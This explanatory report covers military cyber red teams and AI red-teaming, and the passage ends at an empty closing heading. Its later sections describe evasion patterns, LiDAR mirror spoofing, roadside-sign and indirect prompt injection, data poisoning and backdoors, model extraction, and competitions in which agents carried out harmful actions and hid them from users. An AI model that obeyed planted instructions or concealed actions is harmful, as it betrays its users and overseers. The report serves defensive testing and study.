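# Red-teaming of AI systems in government and defence: who does it and how it differs from cyber red-teaming

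## What red teams are and how military cyber red teams work

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary against its own organisation's systems to find weaknesses, so that the organisation can fix them before an enemy exploits them. In the US armed forces, the best-established red teams are cyber red teams, which emulate an attacker targeting computers and networks.

Governments now also want red teams for artificial intelligence (AI), including the software that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera image, the chatbots that officials and soldiers use, and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An AI red team attacks the AI components of a system and the data, sensors and software that feed them. This work differs from cyber red-teaming because an AI system can fail even when nobody has broken into anything, for example when a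 pattern painted on a truck misleads the camera software.

### From war games to networks

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. Prussian officers in the early nineteenth century played *Kriegsspiel*, a map exercise with blocks for troops, in which blue stood for their own side and red for the enemy. Other armies adopted the convention. During the Cold War, American planners had colleagues play the Soviet Union as the red side, and by the 1960s they were calling those players a red team.

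Some red teams still work on plans and decisions. These decision-support red teams argue against their own commander's plan and look for assumptions the staff no longer notices. According to a military handbook reposted by OODA Loop, they work in the intelligence centres of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field), on the Army and Navy staffs, and in Army units down to the brigade. The University at Albany's *Glossary of Common Red Teaming Terms* (2019) defines "Army red teaming" as a problem-solving methodology, and its definition does not involve computers or an attack.

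The other branch went into computer security. In the 1970s, Air Force "tiger teams" broke into shared mainframes to test whether one machine could safely hold secrets at several classification levels. In June 1997, during the exercise Eligible Receiver, a team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, got into Defense Department networks using publicly available software. By December 2011, an Army regulation published by the Federation of American Scientists authorized certified red teams to enter military networks from the public internet, as a real intruder would.

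### One engagement, step by step

*DoD Cyber Red Teams*, an instruction from the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), sets the rules for the US teams and took effect in January 2024. It covers in detail how to plan an engagement and what happens afterwards, but lets the teams decide how to do the technical work in between.

Suppose a command that ships fuel and spare parts wants to know whether a hostile state could stop its deliveries. It asks for a red team during its yearly exercise, a request known as the tasking. The command may book a team directly if the work does not overlap with that of the military's standing cyber forces. Otherwise, the request goes to US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace and must decide who does what.

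The two sides then agree rules of engagement, which set out what the team may attack, by what means, when it must stop and whom it tells. Much of this depends on how terms are defined. The NSA's rules for the attacking side in a 2016 exercise (NSA, 2016) separated active attacks, such as running an exploit or scanning ports, from passive ones, such as capturing network traffic. They counted any attacker activity that degraded the defenders' machines as denial of service, even if unintended. A few people on the command's side, called trusted agents, know of the operation. They sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal when the attack begins or ends, or which addresses, user names and targets it involves. They are needed because defenders who spot an intruder during an exercise may have found a real one. For the same reason, the team reports its activity to the headquarters that defends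 the military's networks.

The next step is to choose an opponent. Adversary emulation means copying the known goals, methods and resources of a particular opponent, rather than looking for any flaw. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplies profiles of the relevant attackers, drawn from all its sources. The choice of opponent also limits the team's methods. A team playing a criminal gang with bought tools should not use a technique that only a large intelligence service could manage, even if it would work well.

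The team then does reconnaissance, collecting what an outsider can learn about the supply command, such as staff names, suppliers, internet-facing servers and the format of its email addresses. Next it tries to get in, classically with a forged email that captures a clerk's password, or through an unpatched server. It need not use the internet, since the Department of Defense instruction also covers radio, control systems, weapons and data links. In fiscal 2023, relatively simple cyberattacks by radio caused critical mission disruptions, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

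The clerk's computer rarely matters much in itself, but from there the team can look for stored passwords and poorly separated networks. It gains administrator rights and moves from machine to machine until it reaches the system that schedules deliveries. It also sets up a second entry point in case the defenders find the first.

The purpose of the attack is what the team does at the scheduling system. The team could show that it can alter a delivery order and stop there. In an exercise, it may go further and deny, disrupt or degrade the operation, as far as the exercise's control staff allow. The finding that matters to the commander might then be "fuel reached the wrong base for two days", with the stolen password as its cause.

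Afterwards the team reports the vulnerabilities, the exploits and methods it used, and the effects on the mission. The command must write a plan for how and when it will correct each finding. It must also reset the network and destroy any records of the red team's internet addresses and signatures, because defenders could use them to recognise the team next time without getting better at recognising an enemy. Cybersecurity staff then check that the repairs worked. A careful organisation has the red team try the same path again, though the department's procedure for commands that receive a red team does not require this.

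Two cheaper activities are often mistaken for red-teaming. In a vulnerability scan, software checks the machines on a network against a catalogue of known flaws without exploiting them. In a penetration test, people exploit the flaws and try to list as many as they can, usually within a narrow scope and with the administrators' knowledge. A red team needs only one path to its goal, and it tests both the machines and the people who should notice an attack. Its report can therefore show whether a particular opponent could have stopped a particular mission, but it is a poor inventory of flaws.

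### Who certifies the teams

A red team that breaks into live military networks can do harm by mistake, so the United States licenses its teams in two steps. NSA first certifies a team, scoring it on how well it emulates adversaries and whether it can do so with minimal risk to the networks. NSA then sends a recommendation to Cyber Command, which accredits the team to operate across the boundaries between the Defense Department's many networks. The team still needs permission for each event from the official responsible for the network. The department's chief information officer settles disputes over certification. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office runs one such team.

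A Joint Staff manual of February 2013, CJCSM 6510.03, was the main text on certification for a decade. The 2024 instruction cites the manual and overrides it where the two conflict.

A certified team must be able to fill three roles, unless the chief information officer grants a waiver. As a tester, it attacks a system that the department is still buying. It may work openly with the system's owners, which makes this role similar to penetration testing. As an assessor, it attacks live networks, and only the trusted agents know about the attack. As an aggressor, it plays the enemy in an exercise at a pace that suits the units in training, and imitates one particular attacker if possible. None of the three role descriptions mentions AI models.

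### Operational testing

Red teams serve as testers in operational test and evaluation, playing the enemy while a military system is tried under conditions close to those of its real use. This follows developmental testing, which checks whether the system meets its specification, and shows whether ordinary crews can carry out their missions with it while someone tries to stop them. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational testing and report on it independently of the people who buy the weapons.

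Cyber testing usually has two phases. In the cooperative phase, testers and the programme's engineers look for weaknesses together. In the adversarial phase, a certified red team attacks the system while a unit operates it. This second phase can come late. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the Air Force began operational testing of its KC-46A tanker aircraft in May 2019 and completed two adversarial cyber assessments in December 2024.

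DOT&E uses the results in judging whether a system is survivable. In fiscal 2025 it judged 12 systems and found six survivable, two partially survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years it had judged 40 of 132 survivable. The share rose from 30 to 50 per cent, but 12 systems are too few to show progress, and they are different systems from the earlier ones. A favourable verdict also covers only what the testers could reach, and DOT&E reports that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testing that year.

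### Too few teams, and findings left open

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has complained for years that the red teams are weaker than the states they imitate. Its *Cyber Assessments* for fiscal 2019 described a widening gap between the teams and nation-state attackers. It drew on nearly 40 assessments with commands and services and more than 60 cybersecurity events in operational tests. For fiscal 2022, DOT&E blamed persistent shortages of resources and staff. A year later, it asked for more red-team resources because the combatant commands wanted more realistic enemies in their exercises.

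In one of its older summaries, DOT&E noted a growing number of cases in which red teams had trouble gaining or keeping access. It called this encouraging but estimated that attackers were improving at least as fast as defenders.

It is hard to judge the size of the shortage from the published counts. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports 45 assessments during exercises in fiscal 2021, but that count covers only finished work, not unmet requests. The 2024 instruction requires every part of the department that owns a red team to report its unmet requests by 10 July each year, and those figures would measure the gap directly. Cloud contracts also create demand for red teams. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires every contract for a cloud service to include independent testing that portrays a realistic threat, carried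 out by a certified and accredited red team.

In a March 2020 follow-up audit, the department's internal auditor, DoD OIG (the Office of Inspector General), examined what happens to red teams' findings. Four of its recommendations were still open in June 2026. In one, the auditors asked US Southern Command, which is responsible for Latin America and the Caribbean, to rank every unrepaired vulnerability from red-team reports by risk, fix the serious ones at once and put the rest into an approved plan. In the other three, they asked the department to work out how many red teams it needs and how large they should be, set baseline training standards for the three roles, and develop a common set of basic tools.

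The 2024 instruction was written partly to close the gaps that this audit had found. It required training standards, a shared process for developing tools and yearly reports on capacity. More than two years later, the matching recommendations remain open. A recommendation can stay open because only the paperwork is unfinished, so this is weaker evidence than a new audit would be. Still, the department has been slow to settle how many cyber red teams it needs, even though it has run such teams for decades.

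The office that oversees the tests, DOT&E, has shrunk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found gaps in expertise in fields such as electronic warfare after the staff cuts. GAO figures reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put 173 programmes on DOT&E's oversight list in May 2025, with 90 removed after an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. DOT&E's own annual report also gives a total of 173, but for 30 September 2025, after the order. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the office added about as many programmes as it removed, or one of the dates is wrong.

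### Discriminative and generative models

An AI red team's target depends on the kind of model. A discriminative model classifies or detects. Given an input such as a camera image, it computes a score for each possible label ("truck", "tank", "nothing"), and the system acts on the highest score or on any score above a set threshold. Developers train the model on many examples with known labels. It can miss an object, report one that is not there, or confuse two kinds, and testers can count these errors using a set of labelled test images. Military uses include target recognition and missile warning. Intelligent Countermeasure Control, a project in DOT&E's annual report, applies machine learning to the systems that warn aircrew of incoming missiles.

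A generative model produces text, images, code or actions. The language model behind a chatbot uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word fragment, picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Two runs on the same question can therefore differ. There is usually no single correct output, so a tester needs a standard for what counts as a bad answer and a person or another model to apply it. If software passes the output to another program as a command, a bad answer causes that program to do the wrong thing. Armed forces have begun by using language models for desk work. For example, the US commands responsible for defending North America have been testing procedures for staff who use them to summarise documents, aiming to save time without losing accuracy.

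### What people mean by "AI red-teaming"

The form of AI red-teaming closest to the military tradition emulates an enemy attacking an AI-enabled system, meaning a vehicle, weapon or software service with at least one important part that depends on an AI model. The team assumes an opponent with limited knowledge and means. It succeeds if the attack harms the mission, and fooling the model is only a step towards that. If a drone's detector misses a disguised truck but the operator still sees it on the screen, the attack has failed.

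When most people outside the armed forces talk about red-teaming an AI model, they mean probing it for harmful or wrong outputs. Testers write prompts to draw out abuse, private data, confident falsehoods or instructions for a crime. Some imitate a malicious user, while others ask ordinary questions, because a model that misleads an honest user has also failed. The testers collect the bad outputs, perhaps measuring how often they occur, and the developer uses the results to improve the model's training or filters.

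Testers also use "red-teaming" to mean measuring whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack on its own or giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. This is closer to an examination than to an attack. The testers want to know the most that the model can do, so they may give it good tools and switch off its safeguards, because refusals don't show what it is able to do. The two activities overlap in practice, since testers who cannot switch off the safeguards have to defeat them before measuring anything.

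Using AI as a red-teaming tool is different from red-teaming an AI system, because the attacker uses the AI and the target may contain none. A cyber red team that uses AI tools is still a cyber red team. DOT&E's annual report describes a programme named CADAVER, which is meant to use machine learning to find vulnerabilities in complex military software.

Official definitions in the United States have mostly followed the civilian usage. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, defined AI red-teaming as organised testing that looks for flaws and weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Its examples of flaws included harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but a similar description remained in the Generative AI Profile that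 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, published in July 2024. The profile describes red-teaming as exercises, often controlled and run with the developers, to look for adverse behaviour and stress-test safeguards.

The Department of Defense defines a cyber red team as a group that emulates a potential adversary's capabilities against a particular mission and shows the operational impact. The civilian definition requires neither an adversary nor a mission, so a developer's own staff can meet it by finding biased answers in a laboratory. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, follows the military usage and reserves the term for attacks on AI-enabled battlefield systems under operational conditions.

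## Why cyber red-team methods miss the ways AI systems fail

A cyber red team looks for a way into a network and then shows what an intruder could do from there. Much of this also applies to AI-enabled systems, which run on ordinary computers with ordinary passwords. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter that the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, wrote for the Air Force, rated cyber access to the AI components as the most likely source of risk. It also described attacks that work without breaching the cyber defences.

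Cyber red teams seem to have little practice with those attacks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and notes that no team in them had exploited an AI component. It treats AI red-teaming as a branch of cyber red-teaming that needs skills most cyber teams lack. Such a review would not include classified work, so military teams may have done more than it shows.

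### A supply truck and its cyber red team

In a hypothetical example, an army buys self-driving trucks for a 40-kilometre supply route. Cameras and a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, feed a discriminative model that labels whatever is ahead as road, vehicle, person or obstacle. A vision-language model, a generative model that takes both images and text, reads road signs and chooses what to do when the route is blocked. Planning software turns both models' outputs into steering and braking. A supervisor at the depot watches ten trucks on a map and can stop any of them by radio.

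A certified cyber red team receives permission to attack the depot's network, the radio link and the trucks' computers. It finds a maintenance laptop with a default password, uses it to reach the server that sends software updates to the trucks, and shows that it could install its own program. It also forges a stop command by radio. The army changes the passwords, encrypts the radio link and makes the trucks reject any update without a valid digital signature. The team retries the same attacks, fails, and reports that it can no longer take control of a truck.

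The team's work helped the army, because an enemy with access to the update server could have replaced the driving model in every truck at once. But the team treated the model as just another file to protect and never examined how the truck drives when someone has tampered with the road.

### Learned behaviour in place of faulty code

Most software vulnerabilities come from an isolated mistake, such as a programmer forgetting to check an input or an administrator giving the wrong people access to a folder. Cyber teams find such mistakes by scanning for known flaws, reading code, or sending a program malformed data until it crashes. They can then usually identify the line of code or the setting to change.

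A model's behaviour comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs match the training examples closely enough. The code that runs the model then multiplies and adds these numbers. This code can run without error while the model labels a parked tank as a bush. A code review would find nothing wrong, and a catalogue of known software flaws would not list the mistake.

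According to Sinha and colleagues, some of these failures are hard to find because they appear only in rare or critical situations that nobody thought to try. They add that engineers often cannot tell why a failure happened, because they understand the model mainly through its inputs and outputs. Cyber teams face a similar problem with closed commercial software, but that software has source code that a person with access can read. There is no readable equivalent for a model's weights, though researchers have made some progress in interpreting them.

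An AI system may fail without an attacker. The National Academies warn that if the training images contain no scenes from below freezing, the model will be inaccurate in the cold. The model also cannot reliably detect when an input is unlike anything in its training data. Dirt building up on a lens, or an update to the camera's software, can change the images enough to lower accuracy. An AI red team therefore has to test the system in snow, dust and low sun before trying to deceive it, both to find these weaknesses and to know how much of a later failure the deception caused.

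### Attacks that need no break-in

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle's roof. Researchers usually produce such patterns by computer, repeatedly adjusting the colours to lower the detector's confidence that a vehicle is present. They need a model to practise on, but it can be a different model from the target, because a pattern that misleads one model sometimes misleads another with similar training. This effect is called transfer.

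LiDAR has its own forms of evasion. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes one that needs only flat mirrors.

The mirrors redirect the laser beams, so the sensor registers an obstacle on an empty road or misses a real one. In tests, this disrupted Autoware, an open-source driving program, and led to hazardous driving.

Prompt injection is the corresponding attack on language models. These models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can get a model to treat a sentence planted in the material as an instruction. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect if it sits in an email, web page or file that the model processes for someone else.

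A model with a camera also takes in text from its surroundings. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a police drone that follows a getaway car until someone on the ground holds up a sign with different orders. The paper assumes that the attacker cannot touch the vehicle under attack or break into its computers, but can remove the sign afterwards. The sign's appearance matters as well as its wording. In one test, a driving model correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign reading "Proceed", but drove on when the same word appeared in other colours.

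Cyber teams also deceive people, for example with forged emails, but they do so to get into a system. A roadside sign causes the harmful action directly and leaves no failed login or strange network traffic for defenders to notice. A cyber team that wanted to alter the truck's camera images would probably start by looking for a way into the truck's systems.

### The AI pipeline, part by part

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can get into a system, affect it or draw data out of it. For an AI-enabled system, it covers the whole AI pipeline. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, a programme manager at DARPA, listed its parts as the operational environment, the sensors, the data pipeline, the communication links, the model in development and the model in use. He complained that people who try to protect these systems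 concentrate too much on the model.

The environment comes first. It includes paint, netting, decoys, mirrors and signs, none of which a cyber team can scan. At the sensors, a cyber team would check whether it could replace the built-in software. An AI team would also check what the sensor records when someone shines a laser into it. The two teams overlap most on the data links, where both try to intercept or alter the feed, but the AI team also needs to know which alterations would change the model's output.

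The data stores hold the training examples. In data poisoning, an attacker gets harmful examples into these stores so that the model learns a wrong response. One form is the backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular mark on a vehicle. The National Academies call testing for all possible triggers intractable. A cyber team would check who can write to the data store, but it could easily overlook harmful examples that the developers added themselves by the approved route, after collecting them from the public web or filming scenes the enemy had staged.

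Poisoning may take less material than people assumed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments). The number of harmful documents needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. A developer therefore cannot count on a huge dataset to dilute the poison. The experiments covered only language models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about a detector trained on images of vehicles.

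Training adds the training software and any ready-made components from outside suppliers. Each time developers retrain a model on recordings from the field, the enemy has another chance to influence what it learns. The deployment software that then loads the model onto the vehicle is familiar to cyber teams, and the invented truck's update server was a weakness in this kind of software.

An attacker can steal a running model by copying its weights file, which is well within the scope of a cyber team's methods. An attacker can also steal it by sending it many inputs, recording the answers and training a substitute on them. These queries may look to a cyber team like normal use by an authorised person. The attacker can then use the substitute to practise evading the original model in private. In a related attack, model inversion, the attacker uses the model's outputs to reconstruct some of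 its training data, which may be secret.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a common taxonomy of such attacks. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI, which is roughly what this report calls discriminative models. For generative AI, it adds supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents, which are models that act through software tools.

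Not every part of the larger attack surface is equally dangerous. Much of the research assumes unimpeded access to the model, and the National Academies think attacks that need this access are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. They except attacks developed on a more accessible model that also work on the target, and attacks that work through the environment. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes evasion harder but does not rule it out.

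### Failure as a rate

A cyber team that finds a working exploit can usually repeat it, and one success is enough to show that the system is vulnerable. An AI model may pass a test nine times and fail the tenth, because the lighting has changed or because a generative model's output is partly random. A team testing an AI system therefore has to estimate how often it fails.

If a system fails on 1 per cent of trials and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The chance of seeing at least one failure in those 300 trials is therefore about 95 per cent.

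If the testers run 300 trials and see no failure, the true failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent, because a system with a rate of 1 per cent or more would pass all 300 at most about 5 per cent of the time. A system that fails on 0.5 per cent of trials would still pass all 300 about 22 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even then, a hundred trucks that each pass 50 signs a day could misread up to five signs a day on average.

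The calculation requires independent trials under the conditions the system will actually meet. Three hundred frames from one video of one sign are closer to one trial than to 300. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports road tests that show how strongly correlated repeat trials can be. The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, with three trials of each. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 never did, so the average success rate of 6.67 per cent was not the rate for any single combination.

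The assumption fails completely against an adaptive attacker, because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones. If the supply truck misreads red signs in low evening sun, and 1 per cent of ordinary trips involve that combination, random testing gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent. An enemy who discovers the pattern can put up a red sign in the evening and cause a failure nearly every time.

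*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) measured this effect on two defences against prompt injection. One marks trusted text with special delimiters, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against a fixed list of attacks, the attack success rate was as low as 1 per cent. The rate rose above 95 per cent for both defences when a search program revised its attacks in response to the results. Human attackers produced 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second. A low attack success rate therefore means little unless the team also reports how hard it searched and what it knew about the target.

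### Flaws that a patch cannot remove

A small change to the code or settings usually fixes a software flaw, and repeating the original attack shows whether the fix worked. With an AI model, the same test can be misleading. If the owner retrains the truck's model on pictures of one deceptive sign, the team may find that the sign no longer fools the model and mark the problem as fixed, even though a slightly different sign still fools it.

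Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that image classifiers remain open to evasion after more than a decade of research. When the National Institute of Standards and Technology published an earlier edition of its taxonomy, it told developers that they had no foolproof defence. Cyber security has lasting flaws too, but they are exceptions. Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, has no general fix, and the protocol that routes traffic between internet providers is insecure by design.

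Developers usually respond to evasion attacks with adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled attack examples to the training data. The National Academies found that performance often falls as robustness improves, and that defences built for known attacks do not work against new ones. Too much adversarial training may also make model inversion easier. Because retraining changes weights throughout the model, it can break behaviour that worked before, so testers have to repeat the old tests as well as the one that prompted the retraining.

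Owners can also add protection outside the model. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, could detect laser attacks by checking for a mismatch between a vehicle's LiDAR position and an estimate from its motion sensors. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports three simple measures that cut the success of deceptive signs by 75 to 100 per cent. One, masking text in the image, could also stop a robot from reading labels it needs for its work. The paper leaves open whether the measures would survive attacks optimised to get round them. Attacks optimised in this way defeated the two prompt-injection defences.

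### Bad decisions and failed missions

A good cyber red team cares about the mission, but it measures much of its progress by the passwords and administrator rights it obtains and the machines it reaches. An attack on an AI-enabled system can ruin a mission, such as a delivery, without achieving any of these. It can also fool the model without affecting the mission.

Wang and colleagues found, for example, that three of the four commercial car models they tested kept a traffic sign in memory after detecting it, even if the sign then disappeared for a minute, and cleared it only when the car drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must succeed at every moment when the camera could detect it, while faking a sign takes only one success. An attack that works in half of all video frames can therefore fail completely at hiding a sign but always succeed at faking one.

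In a simplified example, a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign with probability 0.9 each time keeps it hidden throughout with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. A fake sign with a 10 per cent chance of registering each time registers at least once with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The fake sign is therefore more likely to succeed against the car, even though it fools the model far less often on each attempt.

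A deceived sensor leads to an accident only if further conditions are met. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces these conditions step by step. When a laser makes the LiDAR miss an object, the vehicle overlooks it only if the software gives the LiDAR more weight than the other sensors. The missed object then causes a planning error, which can lead to a collision, only if the attacker keeps up the laser almost continuously and the object is close and moving. A red team that tests only whether the sensor can be deceived may report a danger that the rest of the vehicle removes.

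The outcome also depends on the people supervising the model, who may catch its mistakes or trust it too readily. The National Academies concluded that the effect of attacks on human-AI teams was not well understood. Which errors matter depends on the mission. False alarms may be acceptable in a surveillance system if it misses little, but a targeting system needs its detections to be right.

### The same truck and an AI red team

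In the invented example, the army now sends an AI red team to the repaired trucks. The team's rules of engagement cover the roadside as well as the network, and require a safety driver in every truck. The team plays a local militia that aims to keep fuel from reaching the forward base. The militia has no hackers, but it has a printer and has watched the route for several weeks.

The team begins with 300 ordinary runs past genuine signs, on different days and in different weather, and sees no errors. It then puts up false detour signs. Most designs have no effect, but one makes the truck turn off the route in 6 of 20 runs, all in the late afternoon. The team changes that sign's colours and position and tests it only in the late afternoon, and the truck then turns off in 17 of 20 runs. In 12 of those 17 runs, the supervisor notices the wrong turn and stops the truck soon enough to save the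 delivery. In the other five, the fuel arrives too late. The team reports five failed deliveries in 20 attempts against this opponent, along with the number of designs it tried first.

The AI red team also follows the truck's recordings back to the depot and finds that the developers use them for retraining without checking whether anyone staged the scenes. The cyber team had secured the server that stores the recordings but had no reason to look at what they showed.

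The army retrains the model on the false signs, and the truck stops following them. In the next round it also fails to follow a real detour sign at a closed bridge. The army therefore adds a rule outside the model, so that the truck halts and needs the supervisor's approval before it leaves its planned route. These halts slow the trucks and give the militia a new way to delay them, which the team has to test next.

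### How often the attacks work outside the laboratory

Nobody has published rates like those of the invented truck for real battlefield systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the outline of a programme for AI red-teaming in the field, researchers have not demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the risks to battlefield systems remain largely unknown. The nearest measurements come from civilian cars, drones, robots and software agents.

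The road tests by Wang and colleagues, presented in February 2025, are the best check on laboratory claims. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that make stop signs or speed-limit signs undetectable, and tried them on four popular car models without inside knowledge of the cars' software. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6 per cent when transferred to other AI models, but on the commercial cars the rate was 6.67 per cent. The only two successes involved the stop sign and the same car model, which suggests that an enemy who can choose a vulnerable target may do far better than the average. The cars drove at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park, so the tests provide little evidence about higher speeds or bad weather.

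*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared computer tests of adversarial patterns with aerial footage taken from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. Patterns laid around a car worked best on the computer, where they cut the detector's confidence by 85.5 per cent, but a pattern on the roof generally did better in the field. In the street tests, the roof pattern reduced confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of the normal level, compared with 43 to 75 per cent for patterns around the car. In a car park, the roof pattern reduced it to between 21 and 75 per cent.

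These numbers measure the detector's confidence, not how many vehicles it missed. The study covered one older detector and three cars, and the attackers knew everything about the model. The study's table of field results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the footage may be older than the publication date suggests. In the computer tests, a random pattern on the roof lowered the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, while the optimised pattern lowered it to 6. By that measure, much of the effect comes from simply covering the roof.

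Other tests that researchers call physical are closer to laboratory tests. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports success near 80 per cent against traffic-sign recognition when the attacker has full knowledge of the model, but the test used signs printed on A4 paper, some of them photographed from half a metre away. For *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone to film a pedestrian from a car moving at about 7 kilometres an hour. The detector found the pedestrian reliably when they held blank paper and failed completely when they held the attack pattern. The blank paper is a useful control, but one slow drive is not enough to estimate how often the attack would work in traffic.

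Attacks on LiDAR have shifted real vehicles' estimates of their own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, with all three positioning methods tested. Nagata and colleagues note that earlier laser attacks often fail in cities and indoors, where the sensor has many fixed features to compare, though their attack succeeds more often there. An enemy might therefore find a truck easier to mislead on an open desert road than in a town, but these experiments did not involve military vehicles.

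Signs aimed at vision-language models have produced higher success rates. Burbano and colleagues achieved at least 87 per cent in their best case with a real robotic vehicle. Their rates in simulation were up to 95.5 per cent for object tracking from the air, 81.8 per cent for driving and 72.8 per cent for emergency drone landings. *Extended to Reality* (2026) tested photographs of real rooms and streets in which researchers had placed objects, such as whiteboards, with text written on them. The attacks succeeded in 55.8 per cent of cases with one model and 52.3 per cent with another, and in 43 to 50 per cent of cases outdoors.

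Attack success varies widely between models. In 5,670 trials with text placed in a robot's workspace, *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* found success rates of 27.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent for Qwen3-VL-32B. Attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because it had not detected the text, which is poor protection, since a larger or better-placed sign might succeed. All three models have successors, to which these rates may not apply.

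Public competitions provide much larger samples for agents that work with email, code and web pages. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct ones. Both averages are higher than the overall rate of about 3.4 per cent implied by the total counts, so they must be calculated on a different base. With a selected set of attacks, ten tries raised the success rate to nearly 100 per cent for most models.

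*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a later competition. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes these rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants could read the agent's conversation before they attacked, which a real attacker seldom can. But the averages include beginners' failures, and successes kept rising in step with attempts until the competition ended, so a skilled and patient attacker could do better than 8.5 per cent.

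None of these trials involved a military detector, an infrared camera, smoke, or a trained crew able to step in. They also don't measure how often real enemies try such attacks, which no competition can do. DARPA designed its field exercises with ground vehicles and drones partly to set the missing baselines, according to SIGNAL Media.

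## What an AI red team can keep from cyber practice and what it must add

Most AI-enabled systems contain one or more models inside a large amount of ordinary software, and an attacker uses whichever part is weakest. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, use this fact to make the best available case against treating AI red-teaming as a separate profession. They argue that a team that attacks only the model, or only the software around it, does not behave as an adversary would. They call AI red-teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, and think cyber teams can take in AI as they earlier took in the internet, cloud services and networked devices. They also argue that extending an existing profession costs less than founding a new one.

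### Two bodies of research

The evidence for this view is a comparison of the engagement stages covered in 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. The cyber papers cover more stages. None of the AI papers reports pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. All of the AI papers describe a team attacking an AI component, which none of the cyber papers do.

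Some of this contrast probably comes from how the papers were sorted, since a paper about an attack on a model ends up among the AI papers. The missing early stages are more significant, because a team cannot emulate an adversary until it has decided which one. But those stages may also be missing partly because academic authors often describe a technique and leave out the planning. Six of the seven authors also wrote the underlying review, whose title refers only to generative AI, so the comparison may not hold for people who attack discriminative models such as vehicle detectors.

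Sinha and colleagues think both communities would gain from merging. Cyber teams would learn which new risks AI brings, how to trigger its failures and how to manage flaws that persist. AI teams would get mature tools, agreed duties for the red team and its host (the organisation whose system it attacks), and structured threat modelling, which means writing down an opponent's goals, resources and methods before choosing an attack.

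Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, suffers from the lack of a threat model. Critics complain that researchers pursue small gains in the success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same content with a web search.

### Does the argument hold?

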